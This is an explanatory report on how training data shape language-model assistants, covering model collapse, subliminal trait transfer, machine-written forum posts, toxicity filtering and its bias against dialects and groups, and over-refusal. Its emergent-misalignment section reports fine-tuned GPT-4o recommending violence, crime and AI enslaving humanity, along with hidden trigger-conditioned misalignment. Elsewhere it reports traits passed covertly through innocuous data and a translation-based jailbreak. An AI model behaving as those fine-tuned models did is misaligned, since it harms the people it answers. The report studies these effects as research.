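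Suppose that one in 100 answers about crashes like Fernpad's recommends deleting the search index, while the other 99 recommend reinstalling. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 answers, which become the entire training set for its successor. With $q$ as the share of the rare answer and $M$ as the number of answers, the chance that the rare one doesn't appear at all is

$$(1-q)^M = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

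If the advice doesn't appear in the sample, the next model never learns it, and no later model can recover it. If it appears once or more, the next generation repeats the draw with the new proportion. The chance that the advice has vanished is about 53% after two generations, 73% after five, 84% after ten, and 99% if the process continues indefinitely. The loss results purely from sampling, since no model in this chain has made an error or was biased toward any answer.

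A larger sample preserves more of the rare answers, but it can still lose the rarest. With 1,000 answers in each generation, the advice about the index would almost certainly survive the first draw, but an answer that only one person in 1,000 gives would have a 37% chance of disappearing.

Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the process with OPT-125m, a small language model that they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The model read each passage of 64 tokens and predicted the next 64, and these predictions became the training data for the next generation. The models got worse over the generations. They produced more of the text to which the original model gave the highest probability, and some text that it would never have produced. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers with a remark about translation into more than 100 languages.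 When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the decline was minor.

Developers usually keep their old data, however. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether it matters if each generation's synthetic data replaces the earlier data or is added to it. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The models' errors increased with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the stories were added to it.

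Accumulation also gives later models more text to learn from, so the team ran a control in which the synthetic set grew just as fast but left out the original stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly. In a model that generated pictures of faces, errors rose even with accumulation, but much more slowly than with replacement.

The mathematics of a simplified linear model shows why keeping the data matters. If the error after the first generation is 1, the error after $n$ generations follows a different sum in each case:

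| Training data | Error after $n$ generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data replace everything | $n$ | 10 |
| Only synthetic data, in growing amounts | roughly $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$ | 2.9 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data | at most $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$ | 1.5 |

The last sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) points out that a developer only has to keep all the data to get this protection, without needing to tell the real from the synthetic.

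GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the children's stories in the experiment, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The result therefore shows the value of keeping the original data, whatever their source, but not that human writing gives special protection.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more examples. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) disputes the view that any synthetic data causes critical damage, and argues that errors can stay within limits even as real data shrink to a tiny share of the training data. Both can be right, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

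A project such as Baize takes a single batch of conversations from a strong teacher, which is far from the endless loop in these experiments. The risk grows if its student becomes the next project's teacher. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that the model is likely to become narrower rather than write nonsense, and that speakers of languages with little online text would suffer first. Phrases that are rare in the training data are easier to lose than common ones.

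Keeping human data also seems to protect variety better than it protects fairness. Over several rounds, Li and colleagues mixed fresh human biographies with an equal share of synthetic ones. The gap between the salaries recommended for men and women kept widening, and the models eventually became less accurate for both.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can also pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Such a trait is harder for a developer to look for than stereotypes in a biography. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding any output that contained anything but numbers, they fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often chose the owl.

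The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they came from different ones. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the usual explanation: when the two models share a base, their parameters differ only slightly, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its parameters toward the teacher's, and the student acquires the love of owls too. The same change would have a different effect on a student with unrelated parameters.

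Tang and colleagues tested this condition on small base models by varying what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a student as affected if it gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did.

| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median rise among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
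| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't strictly require a shared base model, but it is much weaker without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested larger OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer between them in either direction. An OLMo student named cats 1.7% of the time after training on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, compared with 1.5% before.

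Part of the signal may be which numbers the teacher uses most. Tang and colleagues generated lists in which each number appeared as often as it did in the teacher's output, but which were otherwise random. These lists preserved 40–92% of the effect in the Pythia models but only 5–36% in the OLMo models, so the order and context of the numbers must also matter.

Transfer also depends on the training settings. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no transfer when they trained all the parameters. The effect also largely vanished if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the original instructions and 13% without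 them.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this account. After training on about 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, a student named the cat 3% of the time if all its parameters were trained, and 87% of the time if only the smallest possible LoRA addition was trained. Training all the parameters could also transfer the trait, but only with far more lists. Developers often use LoRA to keep fine-tuning from changing a model too much, but here that restriction made the hidden change stronger.

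In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used training data closer to ordinary practice than lists of numbers. They trained a teacher to count letters in a text, had it answer 11,000 of Alpaca's instructions, and removed every example that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters. A control student, trained on answers to the same instructions from the teacher without letter-counting training, scored 26.6%. A student from a different base model gained nothing. Dubiński and colleagues call this proof that such transfer is possible but don't claim to know how much it matters in commercial training.

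Other traits can pass between different base models. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people in pursuit of a goal. They had both versions answer the same science and mathematics questions and kept only the correct answers. They then trained students from other base models on these answers and gave the students scenarios in which a business objective conflicted with someone's safety.

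A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful choice 58.7% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0% after learning from the other. This gap of about 28 points is nearly as large as the 31-point gap between the teachers. Granite-4.1-8B, a student model from another company, showed a gap of 23 points. The effect was weaker with a pair of Mistral teachers, and almost disappeared when Granite was their student.

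The answers contained no discussion of safety, but the two teachers would have chosen different words at about 2% of positions. Leaving these positions out of the training loss removed 59% of the difference for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove the difference. Tang and Yen had deliberately made the teachers differ, so two ordinary commercial models would probably have a smaller effect on their students. Still, a student trained on correct answers about a harmless subject may inherit other traits from its teacher.

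Even text that people wrote can carry a trait if a biased model selects it. A method called logit-linear selection takes pairs of better and worse answers and gives each pair the score

$$w = \log\frac{P_s(a)}{P_s(b)} - \log\frac{P_0(a)}{P_0(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the better and worse answers to the same prompt. $P_s$ is the probability that the selecting model assigns to an answer when given a biasing instruction, such as one saying that it loves owls, and $P_0$ is the probability without the instruction. A high score means that the instruction raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Training only on the highest-scoring pairs can give a student the bias, and according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this works even with students from different base models.

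Feng and colleagues produced the effect using 15,000 pairs of Reddit comments from the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset. A developer who uses a model to choose forum posts may therefore pass some of that model's leanings to the student, even though people wrote the posts.

Subliminal learning in the strict sense is probably a small risk when pseudo-data comes from a commercial teacher, since the student usually starts from a different base model. The risk is larger when a model generates its own training answers, as Baize did in its self-distillation stage, because teacher and student then share nearly all their parameters.

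### Machine-written posts on forums

Developers who train on forum answers can no longer be sure of avoiding machine-written text, because people now post what chatbots write. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) describes a detector that scored 0.980 on a benchmark of human and machine text. The score is F1, which rewards a detector both for finding machine-written texts and for being right when it flags one. The detector wrongly flagged 1.36% of human posts from Quora and 1.70% of those from Reddit.

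Applied to posts from 2022 to 2024, the detector gave very different results for the two sites. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarizes them as roughly 40% of contributions on Quora and the blogging site Medium, and about 2.5% of 982,000 posts on Reddit. False alarms hardly affect the figure for Quora but matter a great deal for Reddit. If the detector finds every machine-written text, the true share $t$ satisfies

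$$\text{flagged share} = t + (1 - t) \times \text{false alarm rate}$$

The detector flagged 2.5% of Reddit text as machine-written, but its false alarm rate is 1.7%, so the true share is about 0.8%. The same correction lowers Quora's share from 40% to about 39%. The true shares may be higher, because the detector probably misses some machine-written text, especially if a person has edited it or it comes from a newer model.

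The rise on Quora may partly reflect the company's 2023 launch of its chatbot platform, Poe. Reddit seems to have changed less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) applied two detectors to 223,775 comments from 149 communities. Machine-like text didn't increase faster in communities where people ask for information than in the others. This comparison couldn't detect a rise that affected all communities equally, and one of the detectors reliably recognized only comments from GPT-4o.

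Sorting posts into human and machine text also leaves out the many that mix the two. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models asked to improve people's social media posts introduced a bias into the opinions expressed. A forum user who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar of a post about immigration may publish a slightly different view without noticing.

The clearest change on Stack Overflow is a drop in posting. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less likely to replace human help, and estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6% over about six months. Votes per post stayed about the same, which suggests that quality hadn't changed much.

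Other counts show a similar fall, but without comparison sites they can't separate ChatGPT's effect from other causes. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) reports between 240,000 and 280,000 new questions a month from September 2021 to January 2023, and fewer than 180,000 a month from April 2023. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 22% fewer answers after ChatGPT's release, and 26% fewer questions with an accepted answer. Accepted and highly rated answers are the most useful part of the site for a developer who follows LIMA's method.

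The mix of remaining questions has also changed. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to about 6.7% three years after its release. Intermediate questions fell from 53.3% to 35.1%, so the advanced share must have risen from about 13% to 58%. Mostly newer users left, according to research cited in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). The site's recent posts may be better for training assistants to solve hard problems, but they contain few explanations of basic concepts, such as loops, for beginners.

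Forum posts are most reliably human-written if they predate ChatGPT, but a collection limited to those posts contains nothing about software released since. Paid writers don't fully solve this problem, because some of them use language models too.

Newer posts need separate treatment for each site. Most Reddit comments still appear to come from people, but a Quora answer from 2024 has a substantial chance of being pseudo-data presented as a person's answer. Such an answer may also be worse than pseudo-data the developer generates, because the developer doesn't know which model wrote it, what instructions the model had, or whether the poster checked its accuracy.

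## How training data are filtered for bias and safety

A forum dump, a copy of everything a site's users have posted, contains a lot of text that developers don't want an assistant to imitate. They therefore run it through a series of filters, each applied to what the earlier ones left. Every filter misses some harmful posts and removes some harmless ones, and the harmless posts it removes tend to come from or mention particular groups of people.

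### From a forum dump to a training set

The easiest step is to choose good communities. For its Reddit preference data, Stanford picked well-known subreddits with active moderation and rules against harassment and bigotry. It also favored subreddits where answers have some objective basis, such as r/askscience, over ones about personal experience, such as r/AskAmericans. These criteria exclude a forum like r/NoNewNormal, but they miss prejudice that moderators share or overlook, and Stanford warns that some discriminatory language may remain. Stanford also required at least 100,000 subscribers, which excluded small communities, including any where people with a rare disease advise one another.

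In the next step, Stanford excluded posts marked as adult, edited posts, and anything by a moderator or a deleted account. The adult filter misses adult posts that nobody labeled, and it can remove serious questions about contraception or sexual assault. Excluding deleted accounts respects the wishes of some people who have left, but not of those who delete their posts after the data are collected.

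Minimum vote scores remove spam and abuse that readers disliked, but not sexist jokes that they enjoyed. A fixed minimum also favors busy forums, because scores depend on traffic. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset required every post to have at least 10 points, and a good question in a quiet subreddit may never reach that. Minimum lengths, such as LIMA's 1,200 characters, remove useful one-line fixes along with one-line insults.

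Some personal details are hard to remove. Wald and Pfahler deleted user names and other personal information before training their models on six communities. A program can easily find email addresses and phone numbers because they have a predictable form. But in the Fernpad answer, it would have to recognize that "Dave" is a person. A post that mentions someone's job, village and unusual illness may identify them without naming them.

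Developers find abusive text with a blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word, or with a toxicity classifier. A blocklist catches slurs but misses hostility expressed in ordinary words, such as a polite claim that foreigners can't be trusted. Classifiers can do better, but they often flag different text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared three classifiers on web sentences that mentioned named people. Perspective API flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155 and a classifier used for the Dolma dataset flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged, so what counts as toxic depends largely on which classifier developers choose.

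Perspective API was for years the best-known of these tools. Google's Jigsaw unit built it to help websites moderate comments, but Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will end after December 31, 2026, and that it won't help users move to another tool. Developers whose filters depend on Perspective must replace it, and their new scores won't be comparable with the old ones unless they run both tools on the same text before Perspective shuts down.

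Language models can flag text that word lists and simple classifiers miss. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each guard model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of the 257,210 web sentences that had passed four conventional filters. About a third of the sentences Meta's Llama-Guard flagged concerned privacy, which none of the conventional filters was built to detect.

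Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that guard models flagged and 88.5% of those that conventional filters flagged. These figures probably overstate the usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Still, some of the mistakes would matter for an assistant. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a description of how doctors examine a wart, which is the kind of practical information people look for on a medical forum.

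In the last step, developers write or generate refusals to add to the data, because forums contain few. They may also add examples for a separate moderation model. LAION's *Open Instruction Generalist (OIG) Dataset* included two such sets, with about 66,000 and 134,000 examples, for labeling instructions that needed moderation. These sets can help a system recognize a dangerous request, but the assistant still needs examples of how to respond.

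### How bad answers can affect unrelated behavior

A training set that has passed all these filters will still contain some bad answers. Under some conditions, insecure code in the set affects how the model talks about people as well as the code it writes.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples to write insecure code without telling the user. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. The original model gave no such answers. Some of the harmful answers recommended violence or said that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

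*Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper by Betley et al. on the same work, reported that the effect did not appear when the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The vulnerable code alone therefore can't explain the change.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with bad advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Answers with subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which is a problem for filtering because subtle mistakes are also harder to detect.

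The researchers then varied the share of bad answers in a set of 6,000. In this experiment, the model became misaligned once 25% of the answers gave subtly wrong health advice, and mildly misaligned once 75% contained insecure code. Lower shares are not necessarily safe. Wang and colleagues point to earlier research in which much smaller shares of deliberately planted text changed a model's behavior.

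They also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that can serve as an early warning sign of misalignment. The pattern, which they call the "toxic persona", is strongest when the model reads quotes from morally questionable characters. Its activity increased substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the model still passed the misalignment tests. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

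*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also supports this account, reporting that blocking a related set of internal patterns during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But the cause is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the competing explanations rest on different models and training data, so they cannot be tested against one another.

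Even 25% is high for a filtered forum dataset. Nearly half of the Java security answers that Chen and colleagues checked were insecure, but such answers would normally be a tiny part of a training set. Forum mistakes also differ from those in these experiments, because the OpenAI team had a model write bad advice on purpose.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human mistakes: vulnerable code from public repositories, poor answers to mathematics questions, and general questions and answers that lacked context or broke OpenAI's rules. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also partly incoherent. Among models that stayed coherent, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The human mistakes hardly activated the toxic persona, and good human answers had nearly the same effects as bad ones. When GPT-4o lightly reworded the human answers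 before training, both incoherence and misalignment fell, which is some evidence for rewriting forum posts.

The researchers don't rule out that human text could cause emergent misalignment, especially if it is more clearly malicious. But on present evidence, a consistently bad batch of pseudo-data seems more likely to cause it than the scattered errors of forum users.

Mixing good answers with bad ones does not reliably prevent misalignment. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding ordinary conversations to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment only slightly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects makes broad misalignment worse. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), mixing in harmless data can also hide misalignment,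 so that the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a trigger. On some questions, the hidden misalignment was worst at an intermediate share of bad data.

Later training on correct examples can reverse much of the misalignment caused by bad training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on just 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice reduced the figure to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the data used near the end of training most carefully. Since *Conditional misalignment* warns that common remedies can leave triggers in place, a developer should also test the repaired model with prompts that resemble the bad training data.

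### Whose posts the filters remove

Much of the evidence on wrongful removal concerns African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For instance, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarize the older research in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets and found racial bias in every one.

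Some of the bias comes from the people who label the examples. Sap and colleagues found that annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A classifier trained on careless labels therefore reproduces the annotators' misunderstanding.

The problem persists in later filters. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality, including some that use a language model as a judge. They used 235,490 web texts that a classifier had identified as African American English and an equal number in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American English texts worse scores, making those texts more likely to be removed. The test compared average scores, so it doesn't show how many texts each filter would delete at its usual threshold.

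Most of the filters also gave transcripts of spoken conversation better scores than tweets or hip-hop lyrics. Forum posts probably resemble tweets more than transcripts, so testing a filter on formal or carefully transcribed speech could make it look fairer than it would be on Reddit.

In the same study, Deas and colleagues examined how a blocklist changed C4, a large collection of web pages. The blocklist cut the number of documents in African American English by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole collection shrank by only about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million. The African American English counts are approximate because the classifier often mistook other text, such as lists of rappers' names, for the dialect. The blocklist removed many texts that speakers of the dialect considered inappropriate or stereotypical, but they still judged 28.9% of the sampled texts that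 remained to be inappropriate for a model to produce.

Filters can also misclassify a mention of a group as an attack on it. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 test of four moderation systems on harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The systems classified only about 18% to 40% of these correctly. They classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because classifiers' training data contain many friendly uses of swear words but few of reclaimed slurs.

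The effect on women depends on the type of filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how many mentions of well-known people each filter removed from ordinary web pages. They grouped the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", their term for a group that includes African Americans and other minorities in Western countries.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
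|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of sexual terms | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Blocklist of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The blocklists and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Some of these removals may have been justified, since the occupation these filters removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The quality filters removed mentions of men more often. They also removed far more text but were poor at finding abuse. More than 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful remained after the Wikipedia-based filter.

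In the 2026 audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, the blocklist of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. The comparison included only sentences that at least one conventional filter had already flagged, and some of those may have been harmful, so these figures are not general error rates. The rates for Central Americans were even higher, reaching 95.9% for Llama-Guard, compared with 26.2% for people from other regions. But a region needed only 50 sentences to be included in this comparison, so a few similar web pages could have produced an extreme result.

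Quality filters also favor some social groups' writing. Such a filter usually learns to distinguish reference texts, such as Wikipedia and books, from random web pages, and then keeps pages that resemble the reference texts. It may therefore discard a nurse's clear, accurate forum post about changing a dressing because the post looks nothing like an encyclopedia. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), researchers applied the kind of filter used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter favored articles from larger schools, from cities, and from areas with better-educated residents and more expensive homes. *AboutMe* (2024) reports that the choice of reference texts also leads filters to favor certain subjects, such as news, and therefore the people who write about them.

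Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the safety company Tuteliq, tested five open systems in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating harmful statements from harmless ones that looked similar. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Roman letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew.

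### What several small errors add up to

Small differences in error rates can accumulate over several filters. Suppose a forum has 100,000 harmless answers, 90,000 in standard English and 10,000 in a minority dialect, and a toxicity filter wrongly removes 5% of the first group and 15% of the second. These rates are invented, but the threefold difference is not much larger than some measured ones.

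The filter keeps 85,500 answers in standard English and 8,500 in the dialect, so the dialect's share falls from 10% to 9.0%. A developer who looked only at the total might be satisfied, because the filter removes just 6% of all the harmless answers.

If there are $k$ filters with the same error rates and their mistakes are independent, the dialect's share becomes

$$s_k = \frac{m(1-b)^k}{m(1-b)^k + (1-m)(1-a)^k}$$

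where $m$ is its original share, $a$ is the false-alarm rate for standard English and $b$ is the rate for the dialect. With three filters, about 77,164 standard answers and 6,141 dialect answers remain, and the dialect's share is 7.4%. The drop in share still understates the loss, since nearly 39% of the harmless dialect answers are gone.

In practice, filters' mistakes are correlated. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that profanity-check also flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged. If three filters all removed the same answers, the dialect's share would stay at 9.0%, so with these error rates the true share should usually fall between 7.4% and 9.0%. A developer can measure it by recording which filters flag each post instead of deleting the post at the first flag.

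### Removing toxic text or keeping some of it

The case for removing offensive text is that a model learns to reproduce the text it is trained on, including insults, and a developer can't count on later training to suppress them.

The argument for keeping some toxic text is that a model has to recognize abuse to avoid it or help someone who receives it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by pretraining small models (one billion parameters each) on clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and sexist posts. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised 4chan's share from zero to 25% in steps of five points. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

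More 4chan text in the training data made the models better at detecting toxic statements. It also made their own output more toxic at first, but that toxicity was easier to reduce. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%. The scores, from Perspective, measure the toxicity of the models' replies to a set of difficult prompts from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
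|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means changing the model's internal activity while it generates text, in this case by pushing it away from a pattern associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues think this worked better after training on 4chan text because the model had formed a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. If a model was trained on little abuse, its representation of abuse may overlap with those of unrelated ideas, so that suppressing it disturbs them too. Strong steering also made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan text peaked at 10% and shrank as more was added.

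For supervised fine-tuning, the improvement was less than two points, so the experiment only weakly supports keeping toxic posts if a developer plans no other safety training. The experiment also concerned pretraining, so it gives no reason to include 4chan replies among the responses an assistant learns to give. The models were tiny by current standards, and the best share of toxic posts could be quite different for a larger one.

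Larger models may need less filtering of poor pretraining text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that sufficiently large models are very robust to irrelevant or junk text and can learn something useful from it. But abusive text is a different problem from junk, and a model that tolerates millions of useless web pages may still learn a prejudice that many pages share.

In fine-tuning, a developer can allow abusive text in the prompt but not in the response. For example, a user could quote an insulting message and ask how to answer it, and the model would learn to write only the reply. This lets the model practice recognizing abuse without directly teaching it to write abuse.

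Developers can also label or rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. In one method that Li and colleagues tested for comparison, they labeled each pretraining text as toxic or non-toxic, then prompted the finished model for a non-toxic post. This reduced the toxicity score from 41.4 to 19.0 on the same prompts, but had almost no effect on a second set. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes having Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite pairs of messages from 100,000 4chan threads to remove the abuse while keeping any useful information. Rewriting could save a correct answer that comes with an insult, but it may also change harmless dialect into standard English, which would reduce the dialect's share of the data just as deletion would.

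### How many refusals an assistant needs

The number of safety examples varies between projects, from 13 refusals in LIMA to tens of thousands of examples in LAION's moderation sets. Neither project varied the number of refusals while keeping everything else the same, so their results don't show how many a developer needs. The 120 examples that repaired OpenAI's misaligned model were correct pieces of code rather than refusals, so they don't show this either.

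The content of the examples probably matters as much as their number. Another hundred refusals of bomb-making requests might not have helped LIMA with the question about a neighbor's noisy dog, where the harmful intent was only implied.

Too many refusals of one kind in the training data can cause over-refusal, in which an assistant turns down harmless requests. If every training prompt that mentions drugging an animal is paired with a refusal, the model can achieve a low loss by refusing any prompt that mentions a dog and a medicine. It would then refuse an owner who asked which antihistamine to give an allergic dog. If the data also include the owner's question with a helpful answer, the model can lower its loss by distinguishing the two kinds of request.

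Because most requests are harmless, a small rise in the over-refusal rate can affect many people. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and that an assistant refuses 60% of these and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It makes 60 correct refusals and about 50 mistaken ones. If more safety examples raise the two rates to 95% and 4%, the assistant refuses 35 more harmful requests but also about 346 more harmless ones. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the extra refusals prevent.

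Filtering pretraining data can affect how well a model later learns to refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares deleting whole documents with removing only the relevant tokens as ways to exclude a subject such as medicine. When the researchers later trained the models to refuse questions on the subject, the models filtered by document generalized poorly and also refused ordinary requests from Alpaca's instructions. Those filtered by token were better at distinguishing the questions they should refuse from ordinary requests. The experiment concerned knowledge of a subject, not abuse, so it is only indirect evidence about toxicity filters, but it suggests that deleting an entire thread because of one bad sentence can do harm.

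Training a chat assistant on refusals in one language may not stop it from answering unsafe requests in another. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating unsafe requests from English into languages with little online text raised the success rate of attacks on a widely used model from under 1% to 79%. That model is now old, but developers who write all their refusals in English should still test other languages.

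Refusal training also can't make up for bad answers elsewhere in the data. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so safety training had given the ordinary one little protection.

### What an audit should measure

An audit needs a random sample of posts from before filtering, labeled by people who know the relevant communities and dialects. Without labels for the removed posts, a developer can count what disappeared but can't tell whether it deserved to. For each group, dialect and language in the sample, the audit should record:

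- the share of all posts before filtering and after each step
- the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless posts that each filter removes
- the miss rate, meaning the share of harmful posts that each filter keeps
- the subjects that lose the most posts, such as sexual health
- the number of remaining posts that reveal personal details.

Posts written by members of a group need to be counted separately from posts about the group, because a filter could keep everything that transgender users write about cooking and still remove most discussions of being transgender.

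Both error rates are necessary because either one alone can mislead. A classifier that flags nothing in Arabic raises no false alarms for Arabic speakers but gives them no protection. Sabadin and colleagues found that when they counted only false alarms, the language a system handled worst appeared to be the most fairly treated.

They also warn against simply subtracting the best group's error rate from the worst group's. Suppose a filter has the same 5% false-alarm rate in 11 languages and an auditor checks 100 harmless posts in each. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate might be 2% and the highest 9%, which looks like serious discrimination. The auditor needs larger samples and should compare the observed gap with the gap expected by chance if all languages had equal error rates.

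Finally, the developer should train three copies of the same model: one on the unfiltered data, one on the filtered data, and one on a random subset of the unfiltered data the same size as the filtered set. Comparing the second and third copies separates the effect of what the filters removed from the effect of having less text. The developer should test all three on the same questions in several dialects, including dangerous requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and open questions like those that revealed emergent misalignment. If the filtered model is less abusive than the one trained on the random subset but worse at helping speakers of a minority dialect, the developer can use the labeled sample to help identify which filter to change.
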